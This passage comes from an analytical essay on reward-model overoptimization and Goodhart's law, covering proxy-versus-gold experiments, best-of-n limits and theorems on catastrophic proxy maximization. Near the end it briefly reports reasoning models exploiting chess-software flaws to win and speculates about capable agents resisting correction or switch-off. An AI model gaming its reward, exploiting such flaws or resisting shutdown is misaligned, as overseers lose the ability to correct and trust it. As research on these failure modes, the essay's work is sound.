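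Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove conditions under which raising a proxy score must eventually lower true value. The main condition is roughly that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while the others keep true value above a fixed level. Optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute will then eventually push true value below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. An omitted attribute that doesn't compete with the others for resources need not fall, and one with a tolerable minimum limits the damage. But where both conditions hold, the linking premise follows from the structure of the problem, so one can establish it without knowing how the proxy's errors are distributed.

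### Gold and proxy reward models

These results give conditions for a decline, and experiments are needed to find out whether real systems meet them. In the most influential experiment, from 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgments by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a version of GPT-3 against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

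The gold score rose and then fell under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, measured in nats, and the starting score set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β), and the score returns to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 3 nats, or about 54 draws, it would take 12 nats, or about 440,000 draws, to do as badly as a single random answer. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The decline is therefore much gentler than in the eight-outcome example,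 where 16 draws were enough to do as badly as a single random answer.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Their reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, and more training data also helped. The size of the model that wrote the answers made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Greater capability did not make overoptimization worse in this experiment, but Gao and colleagues warn that it could for systems able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs could not do.

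They rule out independent normal noise as the whole explanation, since with such noise alone the true value would have risen steadily. They attribute most of the decline to extremal failures. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in the training data, but a proxy that has learned to reward length will keep rewarding it after it stops helping.

Results for individual questions are much less regular than the averages. When the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its best-of-10 answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best-of-100 answer, about a tornado, had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best-of-30,000 answer, about a pothole, had a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

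The main caveat is that the gold standard was a model, so the experiment measured how far one reward model departs from another. Reward models may share mistakes that people don't make, and the experiment couldn't capture any gap between the gold model's preferences and what people want. A decline in the gold score is good evidence that such declines occur, but the figures for where they begin may not apply to human judgment.

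### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve shape in methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. True value was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, so the judge was again a model. Correcting the training objective for length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse, which is some evidence that length isn't the only cause.

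Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, avoid this problem by using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are either right or wrong. A drop in accuracy is therefore not just a difference between two models' scores. They ran best-of-n with several language models, using the OASST reward model to choose among the answers. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept climbing.

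Huang and colleagues explain why a proxy can be accurate on average and still fail. They measure its quality by its mean squared error ε² over the baseline's outputs. Among the outputs that best-of-n returns, this error can be up to n times as large, or nε². More draws give a better chance of including an excellent answer, but they also raise this upper bound on the error. They prove that best-of-n can do well with an appropriate n but degrades past a critical n.

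They also prove a limit that applies to every method. For a policy π that one would like to match, define its *coverage* C as the average, over π's own outputs, of how many times likelier π makes each output than the baseline does. A policy that picks at random from the best 1% of outputs has C = 100. In the worst case, no method that relies on the proxy can be sure of coming closer to such a policy than

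¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 100 and ε = 0.04, the unavoidable shortfall is 0.1, where rewards range from 0 to at least 1. This limit doesn't depend on the number of draws, so only a more accurate proxy or a better baseline can remove it, not extra computation.

Huang and colleagues then give a method that draws N answers but accepts or rejects them at random instead of always keeping the top scorer, with a penalty for making rare answers much more common. On GSM8K, its accuracy didn't fall as N increased, and the proxy score of its answers stopped rising beyond a certain point. On the reply's terms, this method uses more draws without selecting any harder, so the harm should stop too. The result does show that the number of draws is a poor measure of optimization for methods other than best-of-n.

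A more recent experiment shows how much the evaluation ordering can matter. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward measured citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answers were correct. Over training, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

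Most of that fall came from the model no longer giving an answer. Before training, it gave a properly formatted answer to 90% of the questions, and afterward to 10.9%. It was right slightly more often when it did answer, 65.7% of the time against 55.6%, though with only about 35 answers this could easily be chance. Whether training did harm then depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Scoring a right answer as 1 and a missing one as 0, the test results give these means:

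| Score for a wrong answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| −2 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

Training made the model much worse if a wrong answer is no worse than silence. But it improved the model if a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, as it might for someone relying on legal advice. Sahoo and Shenk tracked the score that counts a wrong answer as −1, which stayed roughly flat during training while the proxy rose.

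It is also unclear why the model often gave no answer. It could write at most 256 tokens and was prompted to put the answer last. As the reward for length drove its responses up to the limit, many answers may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk note that running the trained model with a higher limit would help distinguish this from a learned habit of not committing to an answer, but they haven't yet done so.

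### What decides the direction

The linking premise can be stated exactly for searches with a KL penalty, which are common. The policy that best trades off proxy score against the penalty weights outputs by e^(k × proxy score), as in the example with the two trains, and a weaker penalty means a larger k. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) describes training on human feedback the same way and concludes that it helps when the reward matches true quality and can amplify errors when it doesn't.

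Calculus makes this precise. With Q(x) for the baseline probability of output x, the mean true value at a given k is

E[G] = Σ Q(x) G(x) e^(kM(x)) / Σ Q(x) e^(kM(x))

Differentiating this with respect to k gives E[GM] − E[G] × E[M], which is the covariance of true value and proxy score among the outputs that the policy currently produces. Replacing G with M throughout gives the corresponding result for the proxy:

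- rate of change of the mean proxy score = Var(M)
- rate of change of mean true value = Cov(G, M)

A variance is never negative, so the proxy score can't fall as k rises, whatever the proxy measures. Defending the reply requires no other premise. A covariance, however, can change sign as the policy changes. In the Gaussian case it is the same at every k, so true value never reverses direction. In the eight-outcome example, the covariance starts at 1.75 and becomes negative once k passes about 0.21.

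As with best-of-n, the amount of search determines how far the system travels from the baseline, and the joint distribution of the two orderings determines whether true value rises or falls on the way. Neither can do the other's job, so "more optimization makes things worse" is not a fact about optimization power, and "the search did better by its own standard" is no defence of the outcome. Gao and colleagues' formula has an example of the same distance leading to different results. If developers collect fresh human feedback and retrain the proxy in each of r equal stages, the formula predicts a final gold score higher by βd × ln r, for the same total distance d. (This assumes that the constants stay the same between stages and that the distances add up.)

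For true value to fall as the proxy score rises, high-scoring outputs have to be systematically worse than the other outputs the system is producing at that stage. This can happen through competition for resources, or when the search finds outputs that only score well more easily than outputs that are actually good. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were rare in the proxy's training data, where the proxy breaks down. That is plausible for learned reward models, and the experiments above mostly support it. But a breakdown alone doesn't have to lower true value. If the proxy has become pure noise, its covariance with true value is zero, so further search leaves true value unchanged.

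To find out whether a higher proxy score lowers true value, someone has to grade a sample of the search's current outputs, and grade new samples as the search gets stronger. Testing the proxy on random outputs isn't enough, because the covariance between proxy score and true value may have a different sign there than at higher proxy scores.

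## What each answer does to Goodhart-based arguments about AI risk

People who expect proxy optimization to make capable AI dangerous usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. AI systems are becoming more powerful optimizers.
2. Their targets are imperfect proxies for what people value.
3. More powerful optimization of an imperfect proxy eventually lowers true value.
4. So more capable AI systems are more dangerous.

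"Powerful" can change meaning between premises 1 and 3, even though the argument looks valid. In premise 1 it means skill at a range of tasks, since the usual evidence is that newer models solve harder mathematics problems and finish longer coding tasks than older ones. In premise 3 it means how strongly a search optimizes one proxy, which experimenters measure in draws or KL divergence. In the conclusion, "capable" refers to skill again, so the conclusion follows only if skill and optimization pressure on the proxy rise together.

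### Running the argument under each answer

If each optimizer has a definite power on its own ordering, premise 1 makes sense for a fixed target. Engineers could check, for example, whether this year's chatbot searches harder against a given reward model than last year's did. But the reply proves only that a harder search gets a higher rank on the proxy. Premise 3 is about true value, so it still needs a premise linking proxy rank to true value, and it is false for some proxies. When the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, for example, true value keeps rising as the search gets harder.

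If power is relative to a target, "more powerful" has no definite meaning until someone names the target, and premises 1 and 3 have to name the same one. METR's time horizons are evidence about coding tasks under a stated scoring rule. By themselves, they don't show how strongly the same model would optimize the score a company uses to train a customer-service agent. A model can also be more skilled without exerting more harmful pressure. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger language model started out with better answers, but overoptimization set in at about the same point as in a smaller one.

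Under the target-neutral measure, premise 1 becomes the claim that AI systems are moving outcomes further from the baseline. As that distance grows, the square-root bound on shifts in mean true value loosens equally in both directions. More selection therefore makes both greater harm and greater benefit possible, without determining which occurs. The argument then supports only the weaker conclusion that more capable systems *could* do more harm.

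### Keeping one sense throughout

A defender can repair the argument by using one sense of "power" from start to finish:

1. When people set newer AI systems to optimize a certain proxy, the results rank higher on it than older systems' results did.
2. At the ranks that newer systems reach, results that rank higher on the proxy have lower true value, and are worse than having no system at all.
3. So newer systems do more harm than older ones when people set them to optimize that proxy.

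This version is valid, and people could test each of its premises. But it covers only one proxy at a time, so evidence about a chatbot's reward model would not support a conclusion about AI in general.

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some sub-goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. It could make the argument more general. If it is right, a system that gets better at acquiring money and computing power gets better at hitting many targets at once, so we can call it more powerful without naming a target. The idea also supplies a premise linking power to harm. A commenter under *All I know is Goodhart*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, argues that an agent gains power to pursue its goal by taking power away from us, so any effective maximizer of a misspecified goal leaves people unable to get what they want. But "power" now means control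 over resources, so a defender who uses this sense has to show that newer systems are gaining such control, or would gain it if they tried, and a coding test is only indirect evidence of that.

### Worse than what?

"Lowers true value" is also ambiguous, because it can mean lower than with less optimization or lower than with none. In the eight-outcome example, best-of-4 does worse than best-of-2 but still slightly better than a single random draw. Manheim and Garrabrant count a metric as overused once further optimization is "ineffective or harmful", but ineffective optimization is no reason for fear. An argument about danger has to show that the results are much worse than having no system.

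Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale for this. One end is the *baseline value*, the mean true value if nobody deploys the agent. The other is the *orthogonal value*, the mean true value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a world that jumps to a random state at every moment. For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

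V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

η is the share of the present world's advantages that the agent undoes. In a small example where the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of them. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline value but has undone almost none of them. Marklund and colleagues don't measure from the best possible result, because an agent can fall well short of it and still do good. They also don't measure from the worst possible result, because the usual worry is about an AI that pursues a different goal from ours, and a malicious AI would do more damage than that.

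The gap between the two values gives the target-neutral view the direction it lacked. People have spent a long time making the world suit them, so a large change that ignores their preferences will probably make it worse. Marklund and colleagues use the computer game Minecraft as an illustration. Most ways of arranging its blocks contain no buildings or parks, so a random arrangement would wipe out a city that a player had built. (It would also be very unlikely to produce the city that the player most detests, which is why they place the orthogonal value far above the worst case.)

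However, a proxy is meant to reflect human preferences, and a reward model trained on human judgments contains a good deal of information about them. A defender of the Goodhart-based argument has to show that strongly optimizing such a proxy still leads to bad outcomes.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimizing a proxy eventually drives every feature it omits to its lowest level. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* argues that their theorem does not establish that the result is worse than the starting state. Suppose true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and the proxy counts only happiness. Neither can be negative, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. Maximizing happiness then gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers true value from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if the world starts with 2 of each.

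Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in both cases, because it concerns what would happen if the features the proxy omits could fall far enough. Neth points out that the condition also excludes any true value with a lower bound, though proxies can fail there too.

Neth's own condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. Actual Balance requires only the evaluation ordering, not numerical values. The proof doesn't require a measure of optimization power either, because it assumes only that the process approaches the proxy's maximum. The condition is therefore a good linking premise for anyone who doubts that optimization power is a single number. But as Neth says,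 the result holds only in the long run, so it can't be used to predict whether the next generation of systems will be better or worse than this one.

### Too little information in the proxy

A proxy can also fail because the designer has put too little information into it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. In their model, every outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They define four quantities:

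- *Contemporary value* is the best mean true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot that falls over and lies there is useless but harmless.
- *Primordial value* is the best mean true reward from fully maximizing a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might leave the world unrecognizable.
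- The *safety threshold*, V†, lies between the two, and performance below it counts as catastrophic. It must be at least b, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of true reward under the same maximization.
- The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that understands its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

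The main theorem has two conditions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from one distribution, and what the agent can attain must carry no information about what the designer wants. If p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, the agent can reach the safety threshold only if

bits of information in the proxy about true reward ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ b)

The KL term compares two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability b. For example, if V† is 0.5 and b is 0.01, the term is 2.33 bits. With those values, if no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits of information, or fully maximizing it is catastrophic.

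The factor 1/p arises because the agent works down the proxy's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can attain. If each outcome is attainable one time in a million, the agent will typically pass over about a million first. The designer therefore has to put about a million good outcomes at the top of the ranking, without knowing which will be attainable.

### Whether the theorem needs a number for power

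The agent in the theorem is a perfect maximizer, which the additive scale of draws had to exclude. Marklund and colleagues compare what this agent achieves with a threshold, so they don't need to measure how much more powerful one agent is than another. For the same reason, the theorem supports a weaker conclusion than "more capable AI systems are more dangerous". It applies to perfect maximization and leaves open whether an optimizer slightly better than today's would do more harm or more good.

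Their result about constrained agents does use a number. The agent now chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

λ × expected proxy reward − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. They call λ "optimization pressure". However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy within that budget, and some value of λ, for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. (This assumes that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.) Marklund and colleagues call this *Goldilocks' Law*, since an agent under the right amount of pressure is useful while an unconstrained one is catastrophic.

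Here λ plays the same role as k in the two-trains example. As λ rises from zero, mean true value initially changes at a rate equal to the average covariance between proxy reward and true reward across the policies in P₀. The designer therefore needs only enough information to make that covariance positive. If it is negative, mean true value falls from the start. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists.

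λ ranks degrees of pressure only for a given proxy and default mixture of policies, so it supports only the within-target claim. Its values aren't comparable even between rescaled versions of the same proxy, because doubling every proxy reward has the same effect as doubling λ.

Marklund and colleagues describe a lower λ as constraining the agent's capabilities, which can again confuse skill with optimization pressure. The agent understands its environment completely at every value of λ, but a lower value keeps its policy closer to the default, so it uses less of what it knows. This is good news for developers because a highly skilled system could be safe under light pressure. However, a low score on a skills test would not show that the pressure is light.

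### How demanding is the bound?

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, which would be impractical. The terabyte figure is misleading because the theorem depends on how many bits it takes to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe one fully. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about 10 bits would be enough, however long the full description.

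Safe outcomes could be much rarer than that. In a Minecraft world with 440 kinds of block, requiring specific contents at a million positions allows only one arrangement in 440^1,000,000, which takes about 8.8 million bits to pick out. That is only about a megabyte, so most of the difficulty has to come from attainability.

Attainability depends heavily on how far the agent can generalize. If rewards are independent, the agent learns nothing about other outcomes from learning that one is good. Human preferences aren't like this, so a second theorem sorts outcomes into groups, each with a single reward, and uses the attainability of a group instead of an outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this needn't help, because similar outcomes may be attainable in the same environments. If a million similar outcomes are always available or unavailable together, the group is no easier to attain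 than one of its members. But if each is available one time in a million, independently of the others, at least one is available 63% of the time, and the bound in the earlier example falls from 2.33 million bits to less than 4. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes, and the force of the theorem depends on where.

Another questionable condition is that what is attainable gives no information about what is desirable. Marklund and colleagues mention, in their paper on the definition of catastrophe, that people want oxygen because they evolved on a planet that has it.

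Even so, the bound is a useful check on current practice. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on about 90,000 comparisons, and each comparison supplies at most one bit, so the comparisons alone would fall far short of 2.33 million bits. A reward model built on a language model also draws on that model's training text, which contains a great deal of information about human preferences, but nobody knows how much of that information ends up in the proxy.

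The theorem also assumes that the designer can't revise the proxy after the agent starts to learn. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents could keep learning what people want while they act, but leave for future work the question of when this would prevent a catastrophe. They also leave open whether their results apply to systems that finish training before deployment, since these systems don't explicitly optimize an objective while people use them.

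### What a limit on optimization would cap

Maier and colleagues want to limit the optimization of general-purpose AI whether or not anyone can calculate where the harm begins. They argue that nobody can express what a developer really wants as a formula, so nobody can know how the proxy's errors behave at extreme scores. They therefore see no way to tell in advance where further optimization starts to do harm. Past that point, they expect capable agents to resist correction because it would lower their scores. The damage could then be irreversible by the time anyone noticed.

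Goodhart-based arguments are right that the turning point is hard to locate. Suppose seven ordinary answers, worth 1 to 7, are about equally likely, and a worthless fabrication with a higher proxy score than any of them comes up once in a million draws. Best-of-n then becomes worse than a single random draw when n reaches about 560,000. If the fabrication comes up once in a billion draws, this happens at about 560 million. A designer who graded a thousand ordinary answers would almost certainly see no fabrication in either case, and so couldn't tell which limit to set on n.

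Maier and colleagues are less convincing when they call serious harm a "plausible default". They reason that a proxy for human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, so its errors probably have heavier tails than true value does. But heavy tails alone don't make serious harm likely, because an error that is independent of true value can't make the results worse than a random draw. Harm on the scale they fear requires high scores to go with especially bad outcomes, and they don't show that this is likely. Their case for a limit therefore depends mostly on caution about a possible irreversible loss.

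A limit also has to apply to some quantity. Maier and colleagues formally represent strong optimization by considering only the models whose proxy scores are in the top fraction α, and letting α shrink. This is a quantile on a target ordering, so −log₂ α is Yudkowsky's measure applied to models, and an α of one in a thousand is about 10 bits. The baseline is the distribution of models that a training process would produce. No company could estimate this distribution for its largest models without training many of them, so a regulator couldn't determine α from one training run.

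As practical measures, Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting model size. These limit effort and capacity, neither of which has a fixed relation to α. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a smaller language model would not have moved the peak much, and a smaller reward model would have made the decline steeper. Restricting model size might still reduce an agent's ability to evade control, which is Maier and colleagues' other concern, though it would do so by limiting the agent's skill.

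The target-neutral measures suit their argument better. A cap on probability ratios, like the quantilizer's, limits expected harm wherever the turning point is, though it has the quantilizer's weaknesses and also limits the good the system can do. Maier and colleagues don't propose this version, but it fits best because nobody can find the turning point.

### Knowing only that the proxy is imperfect

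Some critics say that people who make these arguments assert that Goodhart failures are robust without showing it. The evidence partly supports these critics. Marklund and colleagues write that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research are harmless, and that designers can usually fix the objective once they see the problem. Maier and colleagues cite reasoning models that were told to beat a chess engine and exploited flaws in the game's software once they inferred that they couldn't win legally. This is good evidence that capable systems exploit imperfect targets, but not evidence of a catastrophe.

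Armstrong's post shows that maximizing a proxy can be the best policy even when the proxy is probably imperfect. True value is U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is whatever the proxy gets wrong. If the designer knows V and knows that W probably isn't zero, but considers every possible W exactly as likely as −W, the errors cancel on average. The policy that maximizes the proxy then has the highest expected true value.

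Armstrong's example is a nail factory whose proxy counts straight pieces of metal. Suppose the factory makes 100 good nails by default, and a powerful agent would make a million pieces of metal, none of them usable nails. If true value is the number of nails, it falls from 100 to 0. If the proxy's error is reversed, true value is twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, and it rises from 100 to two million. A designer who thought the two possibilities equally likely would expect a true value of one million and would let the agent go ahead.

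Nobody would think them equally likely, of course. Armstrong's point is that people who invoke Goodhart's law already believe something stronger than "the proxy is imperfect", namely that full maximization of the proxy would be worse than some default policy. In symbols, with means taken under each policy, this belief is

W(default) − W(maximizer) > V(maximizer) − V(default)

The right-hand side can't be negative, because the maximizer does at least as well on the proxy V. So the maximizer must do worse on W, by more than it gains on V. An agent that knew this would no longer treat W and −W alike, and would maximize the proxy plus its revised estimate of the error. The restriction is tighter for more powerful agents, since a larger gain on V implies a larger loss on W. Armstrong concludes that even this small piece of knowledge reduces the Goodhart problem considerably, though he grants that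 it isn't enough to find the right goal.

That conclusion is too optimistic for agents with many options. The restriction applies only to the policy that exactly maximizes the proxy. A commenter pointed out that the agent could choose a very different policy with nearly as high a proxy score, and the restriction would barely limit the error there unless the two policies' errors were related. Another asked how an agent that knows only the proxy could estimate the error at all. Someone conceded in a reply that a single bit of information isn't much use. Elsewhere in the thread, Armstrong said that we probably know quite a bit more than this, and that he would add more information in later work.

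The post still helps both sides see what they disagree about. A critic is right that maximizing a proxy is not necessarily harmful just because the proxy is imperfect. A defender can answer that nobody should treat errors in both directions as equally likely, because the present world is already unusually good by human standards and has further to fall. Another commenter under the post makes this point, which is the same idea as Marklund and colleagues' gap between baseline and orthogonal value. Neth's Actual Balance states it precisely for features that a proxy omits. The critic then has to say which of these conditions fails for a particular system, and the defender has to show that the system is likely to get far enough for them to matter.

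A critic could also say that people will notice the harm and stop. Neth considers a policy like this, where people optimize a proxy while things seem to be improving, stop when they get worse, and then look for a better proxy. The policy requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling, and Neth thinks it is a plausible remedy in public policy. For AI, it also requires that the system let people switch it off, and he warns that it might not.
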